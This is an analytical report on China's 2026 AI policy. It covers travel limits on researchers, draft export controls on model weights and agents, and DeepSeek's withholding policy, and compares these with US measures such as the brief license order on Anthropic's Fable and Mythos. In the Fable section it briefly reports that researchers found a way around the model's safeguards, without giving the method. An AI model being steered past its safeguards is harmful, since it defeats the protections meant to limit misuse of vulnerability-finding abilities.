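China's treatment of AI specialists has come closest to its treatment of nuclear scientists in its restrictions on travel. Both groups need permission to leave the country because of what they know. The requirement also covers the families of some AI executives and some nuclear scientists.

Inside China, AI researchers have more freedom than the scientists who built the bomb. The state decided where the bomb's scientists worked, but no known rule lets officials assign an Alibaba researcher to DeepSeek. AI researchers can change employers for better pay or more interesting work. They also publish papers and models that foreign competitors study, whereas the bomb's designers worked in secret. An AI founder can become extremely rich, as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has.

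The bomb program had no real counterpart to controls on deals, because the Ninth Institute had no private shareholders who could sell it to an American company. AI companies do have private owners who can sell them, and the state responded by stopping a foreign company from owning Manus, without taking Manus over itself. Xiao Hong and the other founders again run the company, with private investors.

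### Costs and justifications

Chinese officials say the new rules protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests", the phrase that opens the exit regulation. Bloomberg's sources say the travel approvals are meant more specifically to keep important technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. The Manus case added to officials' worries about losing talent, though Newtalk notes there is no evidence that it directly caused the travel restrictions.

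The main objection to these controls is that people may leave sooner. Engineers lose some freedom once they become important enough to need approval, so ambitious ones may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or go abroad. Bloomberg raised this possibility in September and also warned of a chilling effect on the technology industry. Founders have the same reason to leave early. Manus was vulnerable because it had started in Beijing and moved later, so the next team may register in Singapore before starting development.

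Travel limits could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. The bomb and missile programs depended on scientists who had studied abroad and come home. A Chinese researcher at an American lab today has to consider that taking a job in Hangzhou may restrict their later travel, and perhaps that of their spouse and children. Xiao and Ji went to Beijing for a meeting and could not leave, which gave others in their position another reason for caution.

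There is some evidence of anxiety but little of an exodus. Before the exit regulation took effect, people in Beijing discussed whether to renew their passports early, and an immigration agency there reported more inquiries about New Zealand. Those worries were not specific to AI. No public data show whether more AI researchers have left China since the first reports in May.

The cost to investors is easier to see. Kenneth Zhou advises founders and their backers not to assume that they can sell a valuable company to a foreign buyer if its technology is strategically sensitive. A start-up is worth less to investors from the beginning if the highest-paying buyers are out of reach. Manus raised money easily after the split, but its case was unusually favorable because its revenue had grown so fast. A young company with little revenue would depend more on the hope of a sale, and would need investors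 willing to wait for a stock market listing or a Chinese buyer.

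## Export controls on models and the policy on open release

Several leading Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish the weights of some of their best models. Anyone can download the weights, and the labs cannot take back the copies. In the 1960s, by contrast, the government kept its bomb designs secret. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would cover the most capable Chinese models, with lenient terms for labs that publish their weights.

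### Why labs publish their weights

A published model can reach customers that a Chinese company would struggle to serve itself. A foreign company that does not want to send its data to China can run the model on its own computers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, and adapt it to its needs. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes Chinese open models as a cheaper alternative for developers and research institutions that would otherwise depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

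Publishing a model's weights also saves the lab computing power. Every answer the lab sells through an API uses chips it owns or rents, while people who download the weights use their own. This saving matters in China, where the shortage of leading chips affects running and safety-testing models as well as training them, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Outside developers also find faults in the model and adapt it to other hardware. A famous model also advertises a young lab to researchers and investors.

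The main commercial drawback of open release is that any cloud company can offer the same model and compete with the lab's own API. Labs limit this loss by keeping their training data and much of their method private, and by keeping some models closed. Baidu has not published the weights of ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both open and closed models.

The state had its own reasons to encourage open release. The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, and free weights let a factory or a county government adopt it without paying a developer. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the state's policy goals include promoting an "open-source ecosystem", along with better models, more data and more computing power. Chinese officials generally use "open source" for published weights, even when the training data stays secret.

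Free models also give China influence in countries that cannot afford American services. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, cooperation and sharing. By then, China's commerce ministry was already discussing limits with the companies that release these models.

### From the summer meetings to the October draft

The commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in June and early July and discussed both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials from the planning agency also attended. Two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models, according to The Straits Times. Part of the background was official alarm about Mythos, an American model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

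Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but pointed to a proposal by Chinese legal scholars as a hint. At a roundtable in May, the scholars discussed sorting open-source AI into three tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to file some information. More advanced technology would need a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from releasing them publicly, or could offer them only inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gave the idea some standing but did not make it government policy. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed that nothing had been decided and that this was the only proposal in writing.

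The Financial Times reported on 21 July that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) among the companies.

Officials had started on the draft in the first half of the year, according to the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told the account that the technical criteria for AI kept changing over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published text met many of the companies' requests. Yuyuan Tantian was defending the policy, but the lawyers' description fits the published text, which is milder than the summer's reports had suggested.

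### What the draft adds

The export catalogue dates from 2001 and sorts technologies into two lists. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list and need a license to export anything on the restricted list. All other technology can be exported freely, but the exporter must register the contract, as the commerce ministry explained when it last changed the catalogue in July 2025. The catalogue does not explain how officials decide whether to grant a license. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the 2023 version, notes that other laws and regulations cover this.

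On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (2026), which proposes adding 14 technologies to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI group covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's full explanation, which gives an AI example for each list. The proposal would prohibit exporting AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, and restrict exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The restricted list also includes designs for AI chips and the technology for linking chips in very large clusters. The controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, so a Chinese chip designer could sell its chips abroad but would need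 a license to sell the design.

For models, most of the criteria are numerical. According to the news magazine Nanfengchuang, a large model's core technology would be restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Reaching 10^26 calculations would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips almost four months at full speed, and longer in practice. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Nanfengchuang places it in the world's top ten. The third condition covers China's best models almost by definition, however small or cheap to train they become. It is the hardest to apply, because rankings differ and a lab starting to train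 a model cannot know where it will rank.

The public could comment until 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries issued a final version in the three weeks after that, but the previous large revision took much longer. The ministry published that draft on 30 December 2022, comments closed on 28 January 2023, and the final catalogue came out in December 2023. Officials may move faster with AI. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the October announcement requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies.

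### Four cases

The ministry says the main question in each case is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table applies the draft to the main cases and adds two rows for close variants.

| Case | Since 16 October 2026 | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| API access from abroad to a restricted model | Free | Free |
| Weights that are already public | Free | Free |
| New open release of a restricted model | Register | Automatic license |
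| Export of a model trained on "important data" | Register | License |
| Export of a model trained on "core data" | Register | Banned |
| Export of a high-performing agent built for defense or critical infrastructure | Register | Banned |

**API access from abroad.** When a developer in Brazil sends prompts to Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers in China, the weights stay on those servers, so the ministry does not count this as exporting the model's technology. It takes the same view of apps, websites, online software subscriptions and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

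If Moonshot copies the model to a data center in Malaysia to serve the same developer, however, it needs a license because the weights leave China. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the license can be automatic if the company uses its own cloud abroad. The ministry gives a company's own cloud as one example of a setting with manageable risk, so it is unclear whether a rented data center qualifies. This matters to Chinese developers because they rent a lot of computing power in Southeast Asia.

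The draft does not cover technology in the public domain, so models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are exempt. A ban would also achieve little, because people around the world already have the files.

A new model is different because it is not public until the lab releases it. If it meets one of the three conditions, publishing its weights counts as an export and needs a license. The ministry promises to issue that license automatically, so a lab can publish essentially as soon as it files. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between an exemption for past releases and automatic licenses for future ones. A model that falls below all the thresholds and raises no concerns about data or use would not need a license.

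Baidu can sell foreigners API access to ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model, but it would need an ordinary license to install the model on a foreign bank's servers. A rival that had published a similar model would not need one. The draft therefore gives labs a small additional reason to publish.

Chinese law divides sensitive data into core data, which concerns national security, the economy's vital systems and other major public interests, and important data, which is the level below. Under the draft, a model that provides services after training on core data may not be exported, while one trained on important data needs a license. These rules apply to models of any size. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so someone who obtains the weights may be able to extract some of it.

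Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an industry researcher who calls these models "core large models" and "important large models". The labels are misleading because "core" and "important" describe the training data. A small model trained on secret power-grid records would be banned, while China's strongest model could be exported with an automatic license.

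Publishing a prohibited model would not get around the ban, because automatic licenses are for restricted technologies and no license exists for prohibited ones. It is less clear whether a company could offer foreigners API access to a model trained on core data. The ministry has said that API access is not an export, but it mentioned only restricted models, so the company would be taking a risk.

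**An agent for defense or critical infrastructure.** For agents, the draft combines performance and use. Nanfengchuang lists three kinds of agent technology, any one of which is enough for the restricted list:

- Planning: the agent breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in doing so and 90 percent success on the steps.
- Teamwork: at least 60 agents work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and agree at least 85 percent of the time.
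- Tools: the agent can use at least 200 outside tools and picks the right one at least 90 percent of the time. It also succeeds at least 90 percent of the time when it has to combine three or more.

A separate set of criteria covers agents that make decisions in real time. To meet them, an agent must respond within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat 90 percent of people at standard games. The magazine connects these criteria with military technology, but notes that they could also cover the systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play video games.

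An office assistant that passes one of these tests would need a license. If a company builds the same technology specially or mainly for national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work, the technology moves to the prohibited list. A simpler agent for the same customers would not meet the performance condition, so this ban would not cover it. Other laws could still block its export, because China regulates technology with both civilian and military uses under a separate export-control system, as the ministries stated in their July 2025 notice.

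Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the announcement requires only registration, even for technologies that the ministries want to ban (middle column of the table). A company could in theory register the export of a defense agent and go ahead, but it would be telling the ministry about a deal that the ministry plans to prohibit, and laws on data and state secrets already apply.

### The first registrations

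Exporters have to register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other situations. The foreign-control rule would cover a sale like that of Manus if the company's technology were on the list. An open release fits best under the licensing rule, because its license lets people in other countries use the model.

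The form records the technology's sender, recipient, destination and purpose, and the value of the export. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Exports under way on 16 October also need registration.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews calls this an approval, but the announcement describes only a duty to provide information, not a decision by officials. The domestic filing rules for AI services do not mention open releases, so registration gives the state advance notice it would not get under those rules.

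The two cases are encouraging for other labs but do not prove much. Yuyuan Tantian, which had an obvious interest in reporting that the system worked, did not name the models or say whether they met any of the thresholds. The cases also involved well-known companies in the first week, when officials wanted to calm the industry, so they were the least likely to run into trouble. A better test would be a lab that wanted to publish a model whose abilities worried the security services.

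### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 addressed when the company would withhold a model's weights. The policy came less than three weeks after the comment period on the draft closed, which raises the question of whether the company or the state was behind it.

The October draft did not require such a policy. Even a model in the world's top ten would get an automatic license if its developer wanted to publish it. DeepSeek would have to withhold a model only if one of the bans applied, for example because the model was trained on core data. Reuters did not name DeepSeek among the companies at the summer meetings, but its list was incomplete.

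DeepSeek also had its own reasons. Its new investors had just invested about 100 billion yuan and would want a return, which is easier to earn on a model that competitors cannot host. A lab may also decide that a model is too dangerous to release openly, because users can remove its safeguards and the lab cannot recall it.

Political pressure is still a plausible part of the explanation. Officials had talked to DeepSeek's competitors about limiting open models. The internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek over user data, and the authorities could delay its stock market listing. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to show restraint before anyone ordered it to.

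On balance, the policy looks like DeepSeek's own decision, made by managers who knew what officials were worried about. Future releases should provide better evidence. If DeepSeek withholds a model that the catalogue would let it publish and sells API access to it, the motive is more likely to be money. If several labs adopt nearly the same conditions within a short time, that would suggest the state told them to.

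### A weapons secret or an industrial asset?

The draft can be read as the beginning of nuclear-style control. It has tiers and outright bans, which the ministry justifies by the danger that AI could be used to attack infrastructure and defense systems. Yuyuan Tantian wants the system to let officials identify and stop particular transfers that threaten national security. A change in which office issued the draft also supports this reading. The ministry's department for trade in services issued the 2022 draft, while its Bureau of Security and Control issued the 2026 one. That change may partly reflect a reorganization inside the ministry, but the two drafts also had different aims. In 2022 officials wanted to make international cooperation easier and proposed removing 32 technologies and adding seven, while in 2026 they proposed 40 additions.

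The other reading is that the controls are commercial, and that officials want to keep foreign buyers from acquiring the know-how behind China's most competitive industries while companies keep selling abroad. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that regular updates help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. The ministry expects the vast majority of AI technology to remain free to export. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the line between access and transfer could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight. Ren Qing, a lawyer in Beijing, told China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) that the additions are limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies.

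The choice of law also favors the commercial reading. The government placed AI models in the same catalogue as solar cells and gene therapies, and the only technology it added in July 2025 was one for making battery materials. CSET describes this catalogue as one of three main documents on China's export controls, alongside two lists of dual-use items. If officials regarded a frontier model mainly as a weapon, they could have put it on a dual-use list. They also cite security for the other industries, including the use of solar technology in space and defense, so the security argument is not specific to AI.

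The legal scholars' proposal would have kept the most sensitive frontier models, its top tier, inside China. The draft's ban on models instead depends on their training data, and its ban on agents depends on performance combined with a sensitive use. A model's general ability can put it on the restricted list, but ability alone does not prevent its release. A nuclear program, by contrast, guards a design more closely the better the weapon is.

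The commercial reading therefore fits most of the draft, and the nuclear one fits the bans on core data and defense agents. The proposed ban on AI technology for generating malicious code is harder to classify, because general-purpose models are getting better at writing such code without anyone building them for it. Z.ai's newest open model can reportedly already produce complete cyberattack tools. If officials applied the ban to any model with that skill, automatic licensing would no longer help, and labs might have to stop publishing their strongest models. If they applied it only to purpose-built tools, open release could continue much as before.

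Automatic licenses also depend on the ministry's goodwill, because it could tighten the terms. It promises to adjust the catalogue as technology develops, for example by removing outdated items. Requiring labs to file before they publish gives the government a list of upcoming releases and a point at which to intervene. It could then move toward the scholars' top tier by ending automatic licenses for some models, without building a new system. Gradient Flow had already advised readers in July to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be open.

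## How far Chinese and American measures mirror each other

In 2026 both China and the United States moved to restrict foreign access to their own companies' AI. The United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June. In July, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that Chinese limits on models "would mirror recent moves in Washington". China proposed export controls on its best models in October.

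The word "mirror" fits some Chinese and American measures well and others badly. Two measures can have a similar aim, such as keeping a technology from a rival, or use a similar instrument, such as an export license, but neither similarity shows that one government was responding to the other. Showing that requires evidence of a response, such as an official citing the other country's action, and dates that fit.

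### How the two governments talk about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They distinguish threat language, which names an adversary and justifies urgent, exceptional measures, from risk language, which concerns harms that could come from many sources and calls for precautions such as regulation.

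American officials write about AI in both military and regulatory terms. The researchers counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. Military themes were about three times as common as regulation in that report, while regulation was almost 13 times as common as military themes in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The researchers think the two texts differ because different kinds of bodies wrote them. They also suspect that threat language was more common in Donald Trump's first term than under Biden, but they had too few documents to be sure.

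Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If so, the security language partly serves domestic purposes. Zeng traces this framing to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the party's concern for its hold on power, both heightened by great-power rivalry.

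A September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fits this account. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks from AI, beginning with the danger to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen accused "hostile forces" of using generative AI to spread political rumors. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

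American officials more often talk about staying ahead. When the government eased its restrictions on Anthropic in June, a Commerce Department spokesman said it had worked to ensure that "America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). Chen's first concern was the party's rule and the spokesman's was the American lead, so the two governments are protecting somewhat different things.

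The presidents' statements are a poor guide to policy. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said at their September summit that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Yet Trump's administration barred foreigners from two AI models without warning.

### American measures since 2022

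The most important American measures concern chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended such "choke points" the year before. Later rules closed gaps. The newest took effect on 19 November 2026 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

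Another advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, wanted to go much further. In 2024 its top recommendation to Congress, which was nonbinding, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commissioners vote in secret, but the commission told The Washington Times (2025) that AGI was clearly at the top of their lists. They had studied what the Chinese Communist Party was doing and concluded that the United States had to make AGI a priority. China's public plans put far more weight on using AI than on AGI, so the commission was proposing a race that China had not clearly entered.

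American alarm grew in early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI had told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later a rival caught up, but OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said nobody had expected it to be Chinese. By June 2026 Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

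The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. A vice premier heads China's nearest counterpart, the Central Science and Technology Commission. Placing the American task force under an intelligence official ties AI more openly to national security, but a task force is far short of a state program to build AGI.

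Later that month the Department of Homeland Security banned federal civilian agencies from buying products made by DeepSeek or its affiliates. Agencies must also remove any they already use, according to China Daily. The ban does not stop private American companies from running DeepSeek's models.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

The American measure that most resembles a Chinese one lasted 18 days. Anthropic had previewed Mythos in April 2026 and offered it only to a small group of organizations, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities can also help attackers. It then released Fable for general use, with the same underlying abilities but more safeguards.

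On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government reportedly acted after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

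The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

The order also stretched the meaning of an export. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had issued three opinions that treated using software remotely as a service rather than an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American law counts releasing a technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The essay considers the defense that foreign labs can train their own models on Fable's answers, but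 finds it weak. People can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version they receive, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export.

On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos stayed limited to selected organizations, much as it was before the order. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

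### The measures side by side

The table pairs the main Chinese and American measures. Reports of several Chinese measures, including the travel limits and the ban on foreign chips, rest on unnamed sources.

| Area | United States | China | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | June 2026: license for foreign use of Fable and Mythos, lifted after 18 days | June and July 2026: talks on limits; October 2026: draft export controls | Similar aim, different instrument, some evidence of a response |
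| Chips | October 2022: limits on sales to China; November 2026: limits on data centers serving Chinese companies | November 2025: no foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers | Opposite instruments, clear response |
| Investment | January 2025: limits on American investment in Chinese AI | April 2026: order to undo the Manus sale; July 2026: rules on overseas investment | Similar instruments, little evidence of a response |
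| People | October 2022: license for Americans who help make advanced chips in China | Early 2026: approval for AI specialists to travel abroad | Similar aim, different instruments, no evidence of a response |
| State stakes | Mid-2026: reported talks with OpenAI and other labs | July 2026: state AI fund becomes a shareholder in DeepSeek | Similar instrument, different aims |
| Government purchases | October 2026: ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | 2025: power discounts for data centers with Chinese chips | Both disfavor the rival's products, no evidence of a response |

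The two governments took opposite approaches to controlling models. The American order in June stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on American servers. China's October draft allows that kind of access but controls the transfer of weights and know-how.

The Chinese draft is closer to a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May. The American rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, and it exempted models whose weights were already public. The Chinese draft uses the same number as one of its thresholds and also treats open release leniently. Chinese drafters may have borrowed from the American text, but 10^26 had by then become a common threshold in AI regulation, and no Chinese official is known to have cited the rule.

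Both governments also learn about new models before the public can use them. Anthropic offers early testing voluntarily, while Chinese labs have had to file their public services since 2023 and register exports of listed technology since October.

Chinese and American investment rules look alike because both governments review deals that could move technology to the other side. The power China used in the Manus order has an American precedent. In 2019, a US government committee that reviews foreign investment pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which it had already bought, over concerns about users' data. However, the American limits on investing in Chinese AI are meant to deny a rival money and expertise, while China's limits on overseas investment are meant to keep its own technology and engineers from leaving.

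State stakes in AI labs differ even more in purpose. In mid-2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing taking shares in OpenAI and other large labs before they went public. Angela Huyue Zhang writes in The Wire China that the American idea is to let ordinary citizens share in the wealth from AI, and that it appeals to both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar proposals. In Zhang's view, China's fund is meant to tie DeepSeek more closely to Chinese chipmakers. Zhang also warns that a government with shares in a lab may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition, an objection that applies in either country.

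### China's reaction to Mythos

The best evidence of a Chinese response concerns Mythos, an American model made by Anthropic. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a government that promotes open AI to the world but privately fears a closed model it cannot use. Two of the people who told Reuters about the summer meetings on model exports said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to The Straits Times.

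Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, gave the loudest public warning. He called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone (Shen, *Mutually assured disruption?*, 2026). On 24 June, during the American ban, 360 announced that it had developed tools to match Mythos (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

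Zhou had a commercial interest in the nuclear comparison, because 360 sells security software to the Chinese government and had a product to promote. The comparison helped his case by implying that China needed the same capability as its rival and could not rely on defenses alone. But the sources at the meetings and Chen's article point to the same worry inside the government, and neither the sources nor Chen had anything to sell.

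Chinese officials could fear Mythos without copying the American order that restricted it. The order kept Mythos out of foreign hands, so it gave them less reason to fear criminals using the model and more reason to fear the American government, which had shown that it could decide who used it.

### What came first

Much of what China did in 2026 came before the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, so it could not have been imitating that letter. This includes the first reported travel limits, the Manus order, and the rules on overseas investment, which the State Council published 11 days before the letter.

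The sequence is less clear for models. Reuters reported on 8 July that Chinese officials had been meeting companies "over the past month", so some meetings may have taken place before 12 June. Chinese legal scholars had proposed limits in May, and officials reportedly started work on the October draft in the first half of the year. The American order may have added urgency or made controls easier to defend, but the Chinese government was probably already considering them.

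Two Chinese policies cited as responses to American export bans came before the chip controls of October 2022. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the bans led Chinese planners to tighten control of AI after 2022, once they saw that companies and local governments could not make up the shortfall alone. Bartley's examples are a plan for data centers and guidelines on applying AI, which the government issued in July 2021 and August 2022. They could have been a reaction to earlier American sanctions on companies such as Huawei, but not to the October 2022 controls, which hurt AI developers most.

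American policy does not simply follow Chinese policy either. The known trigger of the June order was a warning from an American company about an American model. The talks about stakes in American labs began before the Chinese fund completed its investment in DeepSeek.

### Why the measures look alike

Rivalry is the obvious explanation, and it fits chips best. American controls deprived Chinese developers of hardware, and the Chinese government responded by guaranteeing customers for domestic chips. The government had long wanted self-sufficiency, and the controls made that goal more urgent. Bartley notes that China aimed to meet 70 percent of its own chip needs by 2025 but had reached only about 30 percent by 2024. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that proposed the AGI program, similarly said that Chinese engineers would look for other approaches when export controls blocked their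 usual one.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) describes the wider contest as a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make the other feel less safe. ChatGPT made Chinese leaders fear falling behind and losing control over information, so they regulated generative AI and pushed to catch up. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States. In this account, the two sides react mainly to each other's products, which private companies built for commercial reasons. In the nuclear case, an American threat of attack played a more direct part in Mao's decision of January 1955.

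Domestic politics explains other details. The party's fear of political rumors accounts for much of China's chatbot regulation, which has no close American equivalent. The Manus order served partly to deter other Chinese start-ups from leaving. It is also evidence of rivalry, since the buyer was American, but it was not a response to any particular American measure.

The U.S. government's relations with Anthropic were already bad before June. The Defense Department had named the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This makes it harder to see the June order purely as a response to foreign danger. But politics aimed at one company cannot fully explain the order, because another American developer also limited the first release of its new models that month at the government's request.

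A third possibility is that the same technology raises the same worries everywhere. Both governments fear AI that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. The Chinese draft would control exports of such AI even when a Chinese company built it, which suggests that the concern is not only about American models.

But shared worries about the technology cannot explain why both governments restricted only foreign access. Criminals inside the United States could also have used a way around Fable's safeguards, yet the Commerce Department restricted only foreigners. The Chinese draft likewise limits what companies may export but does not stop them from using the same technology at home. Rivalry explains whom the governments tried to keep out much better than cyber risk does, although cyber risk explains why these models drew their attention.

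The evidence that one side's measures respond directly to the other's is strong for chips, moderate for models and weak for people and investment. The evidence is also stronger that each side fears the other's capabilities than that it copies the other's laws.

### Where the two countries differ

The United States has leverage over China because its rules can limit who buys or rents the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers want most, even in other countries. China has no comparable leverage over American AI labs, but it supplies rare earths, metals that many industries depend on. It restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, cutting supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those restrictions were more clearly a response to the rival country than most of the AI measures were, though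 they did not concern AI models.

China can require an Alibaba researcher to ask permission before going abroad, and it reportedly requires the same of some executives' families. The American government has no known equivalent for its own AI researchers. It also has less need for one, because the best-paying labs are in the United States and the people China fears losing often want to move there. The June order would have affected people differently, by cutting foreign employees off from the models they worked on.

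Another difference is that leading American labs keep their best models on their own servers, so an order to a lab can stop access for everyone within hours. China's government could not do the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because people around the world already have its weights. As the country that is behind, China also has more to gain from spreading its models. Restricting them would make it harder for Chinese labs to win foreign users from American labs.

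People could openly challenge the American order. Bloomberg published the confidential letter within four days, and on 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Chinese law allows no appeal against a security review like the one that undid the Manus purchase. The Chinese companies involved in the summer meetings did not answer Reuters' questions.

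Securitization theory defines exceptional measures as those that bypass the normal political process. The American order of June fits this definition more clearly than the Chinese draft of October. The Commerce Department acted by confidential letter, with immediate effect and on a new reading of the law, while China's ministries published a detailed draft and gave the public 30 days to comment. China's travel limits, which its government has never published, fit the definition better than the draft does.

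### Talks between the two governments

China and the United States have also cooperated on a few dangers. In November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the American AI safety institute MIRI, cites the agreement, and AsiaOne still described it as a joint commitment in October 2026. The pledge did not require either country to give up or share AI research, and it does not prohibit the use of AI in warning systems and planning.

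On 14 September 2026, China's foreign ministry rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Six days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to continue talks and proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity, where both countries are vulnerable, but mistrust was an obstacle.

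After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

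The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that none of this amounted to a formal AI agreement. China's one-page statement gave few details. A crisis channel can help if an AI agent from one country breaks into systems in the other and the victim has to decide quickly whether it is under attack. But it will work only if officials are willing to admit to an accident, and each side has reason to hide its weaknesses from the other.

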